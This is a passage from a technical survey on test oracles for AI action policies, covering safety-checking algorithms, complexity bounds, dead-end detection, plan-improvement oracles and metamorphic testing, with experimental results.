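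TarjanSafe is nevertheless slow on this graph. All its verdicts depend on the start, because every cycle closes there, and the search finishes the start last. Until then it cannot store any state as safe, so it explores each state again every time it arrives by a different route. There are 2^d routes from the start to the end state. With 30 layers, the graph has only 62 states but more than a billion routes. iPI finishes after entering each state once.

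This graph has m = 2d + 2 actions, so it has 2^(m/2 − 1) routes. That number grows exponentially, but more slowly than the 2^m in the table. A denser graph, in which the states are ordered and each state's action may lead to any later state, has 2^(m − 2) routes from the first state to the last, which matches the table's growth rate.

Research on verification had already produced algorithms that run in linear time and can stop early. Cassez, David and colleagues, in *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games*, adapted one by Liu and Smolka to games with finitely many states. Their version explores forwards and records, for each state, which transitions it must re-examine if the state's status changes. But it stops early only if one player can force the game into a target state, which here means that the starting state is unsafe. If the starting state is safe, the basic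 version must explore every state that any sequence of actions can reach.

A search should be able to avoid this and keep the linear bound by following only one action in each state and trying the next only when an outcome of the current one proves unsafe. It would process each transition at most twice, once when following it and again if its target proves unsafe. For a safe state, it could end with a single safe policy, as iPI does. The additional factor n in iPI's worst case is therefore not inherent in the problem. Schmalz and Jain timed iPI only against TarjanSafe, so their results don't show which of these methods would be faster in practice.

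Work on such local algorithms continues. Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Fixed Points using Dependency Oracles*, compute one chosen variable in a system of equations and skip the equations that can no longer affect it. If x = y or z, for example, and z is true, then y no longer matters. Similarly, once a state has one safe action, its other actions no longer matter. Their prototype was up to 20 times as fast as existing tools on verification problems. (Their "dependency oracles" are rules for recognising which variables still matter and have nothing to do with test oracles.)

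### Why the linear-time method runs out of memory

Prop-U's running time is linear in the number of transitions, but that number can grow exponentially with the length of the model's description. Suppose the truck from the earlier examples has ten packages to deliver. Each package is either on the truck or at one of the 21 positions from 0 to 20, so there are 22^10, or about 27 trillion, possible arrangements. The condition for failure, p > 20, is still a single inequality, but each combination of a position beyond 20 and a speed now corresponds to 27 trillion failed states. Prop-U must list them all before it can take its first step backwards. In Schmalz and Jain's test problems, it ran out of memory while making this list.

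Nearly all of this work would also be irrelevant, because a run from a given state can reach only some of the failed states and a backward search cannot identify which ones. If a forward search starts at position 10 with speed 5 and tries braking first, it visits five more states and ends with the truck standing still. The packages stay where they are, so their number does not affect how many states the search visits.

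Binary decision diagrams are the standard way to represent large sets of states. Each diagram describes a set as a graph of yes-or-no tests on the variables, with identical parts stored only once. The condition p > 20 needs only a few tests on the digits of p, however many packages there are. A backward step computes a new diagram for the states in which every action can lead into the current set.

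Schmalz and Jain also tried this. The diagrams could represent the failed states compactly, but after a few backward steps they became so large that the program again ran out of memory. This is probably because the diagrams stay small only while the variables are mostly independent. Even for the truck, the boundary of the unsafe region depends on both the position and the square of the speed. Other problems have dozens of variables that influence each other through the actions, and every backward step adds more of these connections to the diagram. Schmalz and Jain conclude that propagating unsafety backwards is fundamentally unsuitable for their problems.

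### Measured running times

Jain and colleagues tested the algorithms on 13 problem domains. Five came from earlier work on policy safety: two variants each of blocksworld and a sliding-tile puzzle, and a problem named Beluga. Four were standard control tasks, such as following another car. The remaining four were versions of the truck on a line, and in some of them the truck can drive in both directions.

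For the truck and the control tasks, they trained several neural networks by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term reward of each action. The networks had hidden layers of 16 to 256 units. For each problem instance, they kept the best-performing unsafe network, since a safe policy has no bugs to find. For the other problems, they used existing networks.

The test states came from runs in which the policy reached a failed state, with at most 1,000 states per instance. Blocksworld had no test states because none of its runs failed. For each state, an algorithm had 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory to decide whether the state was safe.

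Value iteration almost always ran out of memory while building the state space, so Jain and colleagues left it out of the comparison. The other algorithms decided nearly all states in a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe did best overall, both at proving states safe and at proving them unsafe. LRTDP was slightly but consistently slower, although it did somewhat better on the hardest unsafe states. Searches restricted to one or two departures from the policy under test found fewer bugs and saved no time overall.

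The choice of test states probably helped. Unsafe states from a failing run lie between the point where safety was lost and the failure itself. If policies tend to fail soon after their mistake, as a truck does when it brakes too late, most of these states are close to a failed state, so the proof that they are unsafe is short.

Schmalz and Jain ran larger versions of most of these problems in 2026, again with 12 GB of memory but a limit of 15 minutes. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. The largest instances had 80 integer variables bounded by 70, which allows roughly 10^147 combinations of values, too many for any computer to list. iPI still decided almost all test states within a second. On the problems taken from Jain and colleagues, it was about as fast as TarjanSafe.

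They also tried different orders for iPI to consider the actions. The order in which the model happens to list them worked better than following the learned policy's preferences, even though a safe policy often differs from the learned one in only a few places. Every order led quickly to an answer, so sorting the actions took more time than it saved.

To show how the two algorithms differ, Schmalz and Jain built a domain modelled on the game Flappy Bird. The bird moves up or down, and each move may or may not also carry it to the right. It must avoid fixed obstacles, and it starts again on the left when it reaches the right-hand side, so a safe policy keeps it flying forever. Many routes lead to the same positions, much as in the layered graph. On safe states, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's. On unsafe states there was no significant difference, because the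 search can prove a state unsafe long before following every route.

Schmalz and Jain call iPI the current best algorithm for deciding safety in their framework. Its guarantee against exponential blow-up is a good reason to prefer it, since a tester rarely knows in advance whether a problem resembles the layered graph. But its measured advantage comes from a single domain, which they designed to expose TarjanSafe's weakness, and they did not compare it with the strongest general planners. Their published code, problems and data can be used to extend the comparison.

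### Why safety is often cheap to decide

The search is fast on such large problems because they tend to have safe cycles that are easy to find. To prove a state safe, a search needs only one policy that never fails, and one that keeps cycling through the same safe states is enough. Jain and colleagues observed that TarjanSafe often found other actions that closed a safe cycle quickly, by luck. A truck that can stop has a very short cycle, since standing still leads back to the same state.

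Proving a state unsafe can take more work, because the search must show that every action fails. But when failure is near, there are few possibilities to rule out. Suppose the truck is at position 15 with speed 5 and perfect brakes. Accelerating takes it past position 20. Keeping its speed takes it to 20 and braking takes it to 19, and from either state, all three actions lead past 20. The search examines ten states, seven of them failed, and the number of packages again makes no difference. Storing verdicts also reduces the work, because different sequences of actions often lead to the same unsafe state.

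An aircraft in flight would be harder to check. It cannot stop, and it burns fuel at every step, so no state repeats before it lands. The search therefore can't find a cycle in the air and has to follow the flight to a runway. If the aircraft has too little fuel to reach any runway, it may be unsafe hours before it crashes, and proving this requires ruling out every route it might take in that time.

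Uncertain outcomes can also make the search for a safe policy slow, because the policy must stay safe after every possible outcome. If 40 packages can each fall off the truck independently in a single step, one action has more than a trillion possible outcomes. Even the smallest safe policy may reach more states than a computer can visit. TarjanSafe and iPI would fail on such a problem even in their best case, unless they could process many outcomes together.

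### What complexity theory predicts

Complexity theory measures the effort of planning against the length of the model's description, and the results are discouraging. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, gives an overview for the problem of deciding whether a plan exists that is certain to reach the goal:

- With deterministic actions and one known initial state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the description.
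- With several possible outcomes and a fully visible state, it is EXP-complete. It is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve all its instances in polynomial time.
- With a partly hidden state, it is 2-EXP-complete, so the time limit is an exponential of an exponential.

The last increase is so large because a planner that cannot observe the state must track the set of states that are still possible. With n yes-or-no variables, there are 2^n states but 2^(2^n) sets of states.

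There is no general theoretical reason to expect staying safe to be easier than reaching a goal. Rintanen shows that planning for maintenance goals, which require staying within allowed states forever, is EXP-complete when the state is fully visible and 2-EXP-complete when it is partly hidden, as is planning to reach a goal. This is consistent with Prop-U's linear running time, which is measured in the number of transitions, and that number can be exponential in the length of the description.

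Rintanen's proof also helps explain why the test problems were so much easier than the worst case. It turns an arbitrary computation that uses limited memory into a safety problem and adds a counter that goes up with every step. Until the counter reaches 2^n, every state is allowed. After that, the system can stay within the allowed states only if the computation has ended in acceptance. Like the aircraft's fuel gauge, the counter prevents states from repeating, so the search can't end early by finding a cycle. The truck and most of the other test problems have no such variable.

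Planning in general shows a similar gap between theory and practice. According to *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011), Tom Bylander, who proved the PSPACE result, attributed the practical success of planners to analysis and algorithms tailored to particular domains. TarjanSafe and iPI contain no knowledge about trucks or birds, so their success must come mainly from the structure of the problems and may not continue when that structure changes.

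### How far the test problems are from deployed systems

The largest test problems have 80 integer variables, so they are far from trivial, and the size of the network matters little because the search examines the model, not the network. A more important difference from a deployed system is that the policy receives the complete state in all the test problems. A car's sensors do not show what is behind a parked lorry or what another driver intends to do. An exact oracle for such a car would have to either handle sets of possible states, which brings in the doubly exponential bound, or judge the car as if it had complete information. The second option needs much less computation, but it would count the car as wrong for not reacting to a pedestrian it could not have seen.

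Continuous quantities are another difficulty. Schmalz and Jain's running-time guarantees assume a finite number of states, but real positions and speeds vary continuously. Two states of a moving car almost never match exactly, so a search that relies on exact repetition to detect cycles may never find one. Jain and colleagues' control tasks have bounded real-valued variables, but the tasks are small and deterministic. For systems whose only continuous variables are clocks, Cassez and colleagues solve the problem by grouping infinitely many clock readings into finitely many zones. Vehicle dynamics rarely allow such a grouping.

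The experiments support using exact safety checks for fully observable models in which the system can soon come to rest or return to an earlier state. A warehouse vehicle that can always stop within a few metres might qualify, if its model leaves out most of the building. The existing timings provide very little evidence about whether an exact check would finish in time, or at all, for a car in mixed traffic or an aircraft short of fuel.

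## Checking whether the goal can still be reached, and at what cost

A policy can be safe without reaching its goal, like a truck that never sets off. An oracle therefore also has to check whether the policy could have reached a goal it missed, or reached its goal at lower cost. Planning researchers have studied these questions mostly in deterministic models, where the policy's own result from a state s, V^π(s), is easy to measure. The tester runs the policy from s until it reaches the goal or returns to a state it has already visited, after which it would repeat the same actions forever. V∗(s), the best result that any policy could achieve from s, is harder to determine.

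### Proving that a state is solvable or a dead end

A single valid plan proves that a state is solvable. A short program can validate a plan by applying its actions in order and checking that each action's preconditions hold and that the final state satisfies the goal, so the plan can come from an unreliable source. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used a validation tool to check plans written by language models. A tester could use such plans too. A wrong plan would waste some time, but the check would keep it from causing a false bug report.

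To prove that a state is a dead end, an oracle has to rule out every possible plan. A planner that stops at its time limit has not done so. This matters for tools such as AIProbe, from *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, which uses a search-based planner to distinguish an agent's errors from unsolvable tasks. A failed search shows that a task is unsolvable only if it covered every reachable state, and there are usually too many to cover.

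Dead-end detectors avoid the full search by solving a simplified problem in which every plan for the real problem still works. If the simplified problem has no solution, the real one has none either.

One such detector is h-max, which ignores everything that actions destroy or use up. It starts with the set of facts that are true in the state. In each round, it adds the effects of every action whose preconditions are all in the set, and removes nothing. It stops when a round adds nothing new. If a goal fact is still missing, the state is a dead end. Suppose a truck can only drive forwards and has passed a package it had to collect. No action makes the fact "the truck is at the package" true again, so "the package is delivered" never enters the set, and h-max detects the dead end. *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) discards such states while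 generating tests, since an unsolvable state cannot be a bug.

The detector misses dead ends that result from something running out. Suppose a worker has to tighten two nuts but has only one spanner, which breaks after one use. H-max never removes the fact "the spanner works" from its set, so tightening both nuts seems possible.

A projection can detect this dead end. It keeps a few of the problem's variables and drops the others, along with any preconditions that mention them. Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, call the kept variables a pattern. With the pattern "spanner works, nut 1 tight, nut 2 tight", the projection has only eight states. After the worker tightens one nut, the spanner is broken and no action can tighten the other. The projection has no plan from that state, so neither does the full problem, however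 many other objects it contains.

Projections require a lot of computation when the conflict involves many variables. In Spanner, a standard planning domain, a worker walks along a one-way path, picks up spanners on the way and needs a separate one for each nut at the end. If there are 20 nuts and the worker can still get only 19 spanners, the goal can't be reached. But if the projection drops one of those spanners, the worker can use that spanner without limit, and if it drops a nut, 19 spanners are enough. The pattern, which is the set of variables the projection keeps, therefore needs at least 39 yes-or-no variables. These allow about 550 billion combinations, while Phung and colleagues limit each pattern to five million states. A check written specially for this domain would only have to count spanners and nuts.

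### Why an optimistic estimate cannot prove a bug

A projection also gives an optimistic estimate of cost. Every real plan works in the projection, so the lowest plan cost there is never higher than the real minimum. Planning research has produced many such estimates, but Steinmetz and colleagues found that they add nothing when used to confirm bugs.

Let h(s) be an optimistic estimate, which is never above the optimal cost V∗(s), and let H(s) be a pessimistic one, which is never below it. The cost of any plan that a planner finds can serve as H(s). Suppose the four costs for a state are as follows:

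```
7        10       13             18
|--------|--------|--------------|
h(s)     V∗(s)    H(s)           V^π(s)
```

The tester knows every number except the optimal cost, 10. The planner's plan costs 13, so the optimal cost is at most 13, and the policy's cost of 18 is at least 5 above optimal. The true difference is 8, but a lower bound of 5 is enough to prove that s is a bug.

Without the planner's plan, the tester knows only that the optimal cost is between 7 and 18, so the policy's cost of 18 may be optimal. A better optimistic estimate, such as 10, would not rule that out. To prove a bug, the tester has to show that some plan costs less than 18, whereas an optimistic estimate can only rule out plans below a certain cost. A pessimistic estimate does not help either if it is higher than the policy's cost. For example, if the planner's plan costs 21, the tester still doesn't know whether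 any plan costs less than 18.

The same reasoning applies when the objective is only to reach the goal. The optimistic estimate is a dead-end detector, and the pessimistic one is a planner that looks for any plan. If the policy fails from s, finding a plan from s proves that the failure was a bug, while proving that s is a dead end shows that the policy was not at fault. Optimistic estimates can also show that a policy's plan has the lowest possible cost. If h(s) had been 18 in the example, the policy's plan would have been optimal.

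Steinmetz and colleagues also considered whether optimistic estimates might help in comparing two states. Suppose the policy's cost to reach the goal is 12 from a state s₀ and 20 from a nearby state s. A planner has found a plan of cost 15 from s, and an optimistic estimate shows that every plan from s₀ costs at least 9. The optimal cost therefore rises by at most 15 − 9 = 6 from s₀ to s. The policy's cost rises by 8, which is more than the added difficulty of the task can explain, so s must be a bug.

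This argument is correct but unnecessary, because a plan of cost 15 already beats the policy's 20. That is no coincidence. The policy cannot spend less than 9 from s₀, so if its cost rises by more than 15 − 9, it has to end up above 15. In symbols,

V^π(s) > V^π(s₀) + H(s) − h(s₀) ≥ H(s).

The other usable comparison is between two states where the optimal cost falls by more than the policy's cost does. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that it leads to the same result. Whenever either comparison confirms a bug, the pessimistic estimate for s is enough by itself to confirm it. The only way to confirm a bug with such bounds is to find a better plan than the policy's.

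The theorem covers only tests that rely solely on the bounds. An optimistic estimate can still help a planner find the better plan. A branch-and-bound search, for example, looks only for plans with a cost below the policy's 18. It can drop a partial plan that has a cost of 9 so far and an estimate of 10 for the rest, because the total would be at least 19. If it drops or completes every partial plan without finding one below 18, the policy's plan was optimal. The theorem also doesn't cover tests that use knowledge of how two particular states are related, as oracles that compare runs do.

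### Finding a better plan with limited effort

The practical oracles look for a better plan without planning from scratch. One uses Aras, a plan-improvement tool that Hootan Nakhost and Martin Müller published in 2010. Aras removes unnecessary actions from a plan and searches for shortcuts among the states close to those the plan passes through.

Suppose two packages are at A and have to go to B. The policy loads the first, drives to B, unloads it, drives back, loads the second, drives to B again and unloads it, which takes seven actions. None of them can be removed. But after loading the first package, the truck could load the second one too, drive to B and unload the first. It is then at B with one package delivered and the other on board, a state it reaches in three actions instead of the original plan's five. If every action costs 1, the starting state is a bug under the cost objective,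 with a gap of at least 2.

Aras needs a plan to start from, so it can't be used where the policy fails to reach the goal, but the lookahead oracle can. It tries every sequence of up to two actions from s, then runs the policy from each resulting state. In the example, one such sequence loads both packages, and from there even a mediocre policy might drive to B and unload them. The oracle reports a bug if any of these combined paths reaches the goal at lower cost than the policy alone, or reaches it when the policy alone fails.

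The oracle relies on the policy doing better in nearby states than in s. It also takes a long time when the policy is slow. With ten actions available in each state, there are 100 two-action sequences. If the policy then runs for 100 steps after each sequence, at 0.2 seconds per step, judging one state takes more than half an hour. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore looked at most two actions ahead. Later experiments used a faster version that abandons a run as soon as its cost reaches that of the policy's original plan.

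If every action can be undone, no search is needed to decide whether a test state is solvable. The test states come from random walks that start in the problem's initial state. If a plan exists from the initial state, and later actions can repair any harm from the walk, a plan exists from every test state, so each failure of the policy is a bug. The repair does not have to restore the earlier state exactly. In VisitAll, where a robot has to visit every cell of a grid, the cells visited during the walk stay visited when the robot goes back, which only leaves it fewer cells to visit.

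A related shortcut can find states from which the policy's plan costs more than necessary, provided every action has an exact inverse of the same cost. Suppose a walk of cost 3 leads from s₀ to s, and the policy reaches the goal at cost 12 from s₀ but 20 from s. Going back to s₀ and then following the policy would cost 3 + 12 = 15, so s is a bug.

Somebody first has to establish that the actions can be undone. People can often tell this from the description of a domain, but programs are worse at it. Eisenhut and colleagues tried to detect automatically which of their planning problems had an inverse for every action, but their tests identified none.

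### Bugs found in ASNet policies

Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNet policies in ten domains from the International Planning Competition. They used the ASNet developers' policies for two domains and trained the others themselves. They tested only problems that the policy could solve from the initial state, because looking for bugs in a policy that hardly works is of little use. For each problem, they generated a pool of up to 200 test states using random walks steered towards states where the policy did badly. The oracles had ten hours and 16 GB of memory to evaluate each pool.

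The table gives the percentage of states that each oracle confirmed as bugs. If the policy failed to reach the goal from a state, the perfect oracle is either undoability or a special-purpose check of whether the goal was still reachable. If the policy reached the goal, the oracles looked for a lower-cost plan.

| Domain | Policy failed: lookahead | Policy failed: perfect oracle | Goal reached: going back | Goal reached: lookahead | Goal reached: Aras | Goal reached: any of the three |
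|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 65.3 | 100 | 5.0 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 56.5 |
| Satellite | 88.2 | 100 | 1.0 | 70.5 | 37.4 | 74.9 |
| Scanalyzer | 40.7 | 100 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 16.3 |
| Storage | 88.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 13.9 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Transport | 97.8 | 100 | 1.5 | 37.1 | 48.6 | 48.8 |
| VisitAll | 19.8 | 100 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Gripper | no failures | no failures | 0.5 | 15.2 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
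| MatchingBlocksworld | 0.5 | 1.1 | – | 8.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Floortile | 0.7 | 4.6 | – | 33.7 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Spanner | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first six domains, every action can be undone. The policies failed from many test states in these domains, even though they had solved every problem from its initial state. The average Blocksworld pool contained about 145 states, and the policy failed from about 116 of them. Because the walks were steered towards bad states, these figures don't measure how often the policy would fail in normal use.

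The lookahead oracle found almost every bug in Transport but fewer than one in five in VisitAll. The policy failed from almost all VisitAll test states, probably including those two steps away, so the oracle's detours failed too. The undoability check finds all of these bugs without running the policy again.

The result is the opposite in MatchingBlocksworld, Floortile and Spanner, which have dead ends. An average Spanner pool contained about 143 states, and the policy reached the goal from only three of them. A tester who counted failures would have reported about 140 bugs per problem. The perfect oracle showed that none of these failures was avoidable, so the policy had solved every test state that could be solved. In the other two domains, more than 95% of the failures were unavoidable. The walks had already discarded the dead ends that h-max recognises, so the unavoidable failures all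 came from dead ends that h-max had missed. This is expected in Spanner, because h-max treats every spanner as reusable.

These three domains are the experiment's clearest evidence for checking solvability before blaming a policy. The quality of the check also matters a lot, because the general-purpose detector would have left all of these failures undecided.

### How many cost bugs the oracles missed

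The results on cost are harder to interpret because there was no perfect oracle to compare them with. Steinmetz and colleagues call their percentages recall, but for cost they are shares of all solved states, not of the actual bugs. A low percentage may therefore mean that the policy was good or that the oracle was weak. In Gripper, lookahead alone identified about 15% of the policy's plans as wasteful, but Aras improved 90% of all its plans. In Spanner, all plans are optimal, so the correct percentage is zero. In Scanalyzer, the figures don't show whether the 84% of plans that were not improved were good. In four domains, the policy solved an average of eight or fewer test states per problem, so the percentages there are based on little data.

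Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023). They tested nearly the same policies and problems and also used ordinary planners as oracles. One was A∗, a search algorithm that returns an optimal plan if its estimates are optimistic. They gave it up to 30 minutes for each state and four hours for each problem. They compared the oracles on the states that every included oracle had processed, and counted failures and wasteful plans together.

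On these states, A∗ did almost as well as all the oracles combined. In Gripper, it confirmed 83.8% of the states as bugs, compared with 84.1% for all the oracles together. The figures were 34.4% and 35.6% in Transport, and both were 32.6% in Storage. The gap was larger in Satellite, at 53.0% and 58.4%. An optimal plan exposes every bug, so A∗ must have run out of time or memory on at least some of the states that only other oracles confirmed. The comparison also probably favours easy states, because slow oracles process fewer of the hard ones. Still, the results suggest that where optimal planning is possible, the oracles that use less compute did not miss large numbers of bugs.

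Eisenhut and colleagues also tried enforced hill-climbing, a fast local search that repeatedly moves to a state that seems closer to the goal. It confirmed only 17.4% of the Transport states, about half as many as A∗. This fits the theorem about bounds, because a planner that accepts any plan will often return one that costs more than the policy's, and such a plan can't show that the policy's plan was suboptimal. When they applied Aras to the policy's own plans and used hill-climbing only for states where the policy had failed, they confirmed 35.3%.

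### Whether newer planners change the verdict

In 2022, Steinmetz and colleagues judged optimal planning infeasible on most of their problems. Their time limit left about three minutes for each state in a full pool. Phung and colleagues' 2026 comparison of optimal planning methods also states a three-minute limit, and no other. They tested 30 problems in each of seven domains, sized to challenge planners, and the best method solved 75 of the 210. It combined cost estimates from many small projections so that their sum never exceeded the true cost.

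Phung and colleagues also had a language model write programs that choose the patterns for a whole domain. These programs solved 61 problems, but they did best in Transport, with 13 out of 30. In Blocksworld and Satellite, the most problems any method solved was 16 each. In these three domains, which also appear in the 2022 tests, an optimal planner can therefore solve roughly half of the problems within a tester's time limit. In Floortile, the fourth domain that both experiments used, the best method solved 7 of 30. The two experiments used different problems, so this is only a rough comparison.

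*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) presents Moose, a planner that solves small training problems one goal at a time and turns the plans into general rules, such as what to do when a robot holds an object that belongs elsewhere. An optimal planner can then ignore any action that doesn't follow from a rule. With 30 minutes per problem, Moose found optimal plans for an average of 183 of 240 test problems, in eight domains where finding a plan is easy but finding the best one is hard.

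Moose cannot guarantee that its plans are optimal, because the rules may exclude the best one. It can still confirm bugs, since any valid plan with a lower cost than the policy's proves the bug, even if that plan isn't optimal. The missing guarantee matters only when Moose finds nothing better and the tester wants to conclude that the policy was right.

Finding any plan at all has become much easier. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran 29 planners from 25 years of competitions on modern computers, with 30 minutes for each problem. FF, from 2000, solved 537 problems from 42 domains, while Levitron, from 2023, solved 953. But some older planners still do better in particular domains. In Scanalyzer, a planner from 2000 solved all 30 problems, while most planners from 2023 solved no more than 20. In Satellite, one from 2002 solved about twice as many as recent planners.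 A tester who wants to know whether a state is solvable should therefore run several different planners, since a plan from any of them is enough to show that it is.

Test oracles have not yet made use of this progress. In 2026, Sievers and colleagues still used enforced hill-climbing as their standard method for states where a policy fails. It confirmed 27% of these states as bugs in Blocksworld and 65% in both Satellite and Transport. All states in these domains are solvable, so the remaining failures were also bugs, which it missed. In Blocksworld, their own combination of several oracles confirmed 75%. They did not try a planner as strong as Levitron, which might confirm many of the missed bugs without any new theory.

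Sievers and colleagues also continue to avoid optimal planning because it scales poorly, and the results from 2025 and 2026 support that choice for large problems. But the 2022 verdict against optimal planning is now too sweeping, because on small and medium-sized problems a tester can use an optimal planner to find out how many bugs the oracles that need less computation miss. The tester can then decide how far to trust those oracles on problems that no optimal planner can solve.

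## Comparing runs instead of planning

A tester who cannot run a planner can still run the policy many times, and comparing those runs can expose mistakes. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates it with squaring. A tester may not know the square of 4,817, but −4,817 must have the same square, so a program that returns different results for the two numbers is wrong for at least one of them. Such a rule, called a metamorphic relation, describes how two outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a certain way. The tester writes the rule once and can then check it on any number of automatically generated pairs of inputs.

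A program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong, for example by returning 0 for every number. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A tester who uses one has only a sufficient oracle, meaning that a violation is enough to show a bug but some bugs may cause no violation.

Earlier metamorphic tests of self-driving cars applied rules to single decisions, such as "slow down by 25% in rain". To write such a rule, the tester has to know what a good decision looks like. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the outcomes of whole runs, so the tester only has to know which of two states is easier.

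### Removing an obstacle

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with three lanes. In each step it moves forward one row and either stays in its lane or switches to a neighbouring one. It succeeds if it reaches row 4 without hitting a crate. In state A, the room contains two crates:

```
         left    middle   right
row 4    exit    exit     exit
row 3    .       .        crate
row 2    .       crate    .
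row 1    .       robot    .
```

The policy starts in A, switches to the left lane, stays there and reaches row 4. The tester then removes the crate in row 2, which gives state B, and runs the policy again. The way ahead is now clear, so the policy goes straight on, then switches to the right lane and hits the other crate. B is a bug state because the left lane is still free, so the policy's own run from A is also a valid plan for B. The tester can therefore prove the bug without a planner.

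The other outcomes are inconclusive. If the policy fails from both states, there may be no route from either. If it fails only from A, that may be because A is harder.

Eniser and colleagues call B a relaxation of A if every policy for A has a counterpart for B that succeeds under the same random events whenever the original does. The principle also works when V^π and V∗ are probabilities of failure. If the policy fails more often from B than from A, then

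V^π(B) > V^π(A) ≥ V∗(A) ≥ V∗(B).

The tester observes the first inequality. The second holds because no policy does better than an optimal one, and the last holds because B is a relaxation of A. The policy therefore fails more often from B than an optimal policy would.

Removing an obstacle can make a task harder. On an icy floor, a crate might be the only thing that stops the robot from sliding into a wall. In traffic, removing one car may let another accelerate into the gap. Someone therefore has to check that the relation holds in the environment being tested.

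### Results from three games

Eniser and colleagues built this test into a program called π-fuzz. It needs no description of the actions, only a simulator that it can set to a chosen state and that can repeat the same random events. They tested neural networks on three games and chose the relaxations by hand:

- In Highway, a car drives along a two-lane road among cars that never change lane or speed. Removing a car ahead makes the state easier.
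- In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land on its legs. Lowering the ground gives it more time.
- In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to walk without falling. Smoothing the ground helps it.

When the policy fails from a test state, π-fuzz tries up to 500 harder versions of that state, for example with one more car on the road. If the policy succeeds from any of them, the original failure was avoidable. Each version differs from the original by one small change, because a policy that has just failed is unlikely to succeed at a much harder task.

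In this basic test, both runs use the same random events. A failure that another policy would have avoided under those events may still be bad luck, because a decision that is right on average can lead to a crash in one case. Eniser and colleagues therefore also compared failure probabilities, estimated from 50 runs per state. In LunarLander, 98% of the avoidable failures came from states that this second test confirmed as bugs.

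Highway was the only game for which the exact answers could be computed. On average, π-fuzz confirmed 71.2 of the 79.8 avoidable failures in a 24-hour test. A simpler test, which checks that the policy doesn't change its decision when the state gets easier, found 40.3. The test based on failure probabilities reported 553.2 bug states, and the exact oracle found 588.7.

Some of those 553.2 reported bugs may be false alarms. Suppose the policy fails from a state 10% of the time and no policy could do better. If π-fuzz compares that state with 500 equally risky versions of it, at least one version will almost certainly show fewer failures in 50 runs by chance, and π-fuzz will report a bug. Eniser and colleagues leave a proper statistical treatment to future work.

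The basic test confirmed an average of 59.1 avoidable failures in LunarLander and 13.3 in BipedalWalker, but nobody knows how many it missed. In LunarLander, a separate search showed that at least half of the failures in the test set were unavoidable.

The results also depend on whether the relaxations are valid. In Highway, validity is easy to see because the other cars do not react and the same driving decisions still work with one fewer car. In LunarLander, repeating the same engine firings above lower ground might not produce a soft landing. The relaxation is then valid only if some other way of flying does at least as well, which is plausible but harder to prove.

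Gross and colleagues applied the method to Cart Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole. They treated a smaller initial angle as easier and found over 100 bugs. But a smaller angle is not always easier. A pole leaning right and swinging back to the left may come to rest upright, while the same swing from a smaller lean may carry it over to the other side. When a relation has exceptions like this, each reported bug needs a further check.

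### Deriving the comparison from a planning model

For deterministic planning problems, Eisenhut and colleagues automated the choice of states to compare. Their program analyses the planning model once, before testing, and computes a dominance function D that satisfies

D(s, t) ≤ V∗(s) − V∗(t),

where V∗ is the lowest cost of reaching the goal. If D(s, t) = 3, the goal costs at least 3 less from t than from s. If D(s, t) = −2, it may cost more from t, but at most 2 more. A value of −∞ means that the function gives no information about the pair. To keep the computation manageable, the program splits the model's variables into groups, compares the two states within each group and adds up the results.

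Suppose that in state s a truck is at B, carrying a package to be delivered there. State t is the same except that the package is already unloaded. Unloading costs 1, so D(s, t) = 1 and D(t, s) = −1. If the policy needs 12 to reach the goal from both states, t is a bug, since 11 would be enough. If it needs 12 from t but 15 from s, then s is a bug, because the truck could unload the package and continue as it does from t, for a total of 13.

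In general, t is a bug if V^π(t) > V^π(s) − D(s, t). This agrees with the earlier result that bounds can confirm a bug only by showing that a better plan exists, which the dominance function does without constructing the plan.

Eisenhut and colleagues built two kinds of oracle on this rule. The simpler one changes one variable of the test state at a time and runs the policy on up to ten of the resulting states. That is slow with ASNet policies, and ten comparisons are often too few.

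The other kind, called a bound-maintenance oracle, reuses the runs from all the test states. For each state, it stores the lowest cost shown so far to be sufficient. Suppose the policy needs 20 from t₁ and 14 from t₂, and D(t₂, t₁) = −2. A cost of 16 is then enough from t₁, so t₁ is a bug. If a short search later finds a plan of cost 9 from t₂, then t₂ is also a bug, and the bound for t₁ falls to 11. The oracle also passes bounds backwards along the policy's runs. If a lower-cost way to continue exists at some point in a run, every earlier state in that run is a bug too.

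The table shows the percentage of test states that each oracle confirmed as bugs in six of the nine domains. The short searches visit at most 100 states. The last column adds the plan-improvement tool Aras and hill-climbing.

| Domain | Ten changed states | Shared bounds | Shared bounds and short searches | Aras and hill-climbing | All except changed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
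| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 35.4 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 23.2 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
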